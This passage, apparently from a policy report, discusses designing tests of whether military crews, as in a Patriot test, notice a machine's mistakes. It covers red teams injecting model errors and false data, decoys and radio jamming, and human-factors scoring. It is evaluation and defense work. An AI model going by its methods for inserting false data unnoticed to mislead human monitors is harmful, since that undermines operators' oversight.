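Plan-focused red teams are well placed to decide what the test should examine. They could list each point where a plan depends on someone noticing a machine's mistake, then rank those points by the harm an unnoticed mistake would do. They could also make the test scenario more realistic by asking what happens if the communications equipment arrives late or the enemy runs out of missiles.

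System-focused red teams could supply the errors, since they know how to make a model fail and how to insert false data unnoticed. They could also add mistakes an enemy might cause, such as those produced by a good decoy. They might jam the crew's radio link too, preferably in a separate session, because testers who combined jamming with false labels would have trouble telling which one had misled the crew.

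Human-factors specialists should still run and score the test. Red teams generally have little training in measuring human performance, and a team that has worked hard on a deception may want it to succeed. Before the first session, the test plan should also name an official who has authority over both the equipment and the crews' training and who must respond to the findings in writing. Hawley writes that after the 2006 Patriot test, apparently only the Army's operations chief (the G3) could have ordered the training commands to produce a plan.
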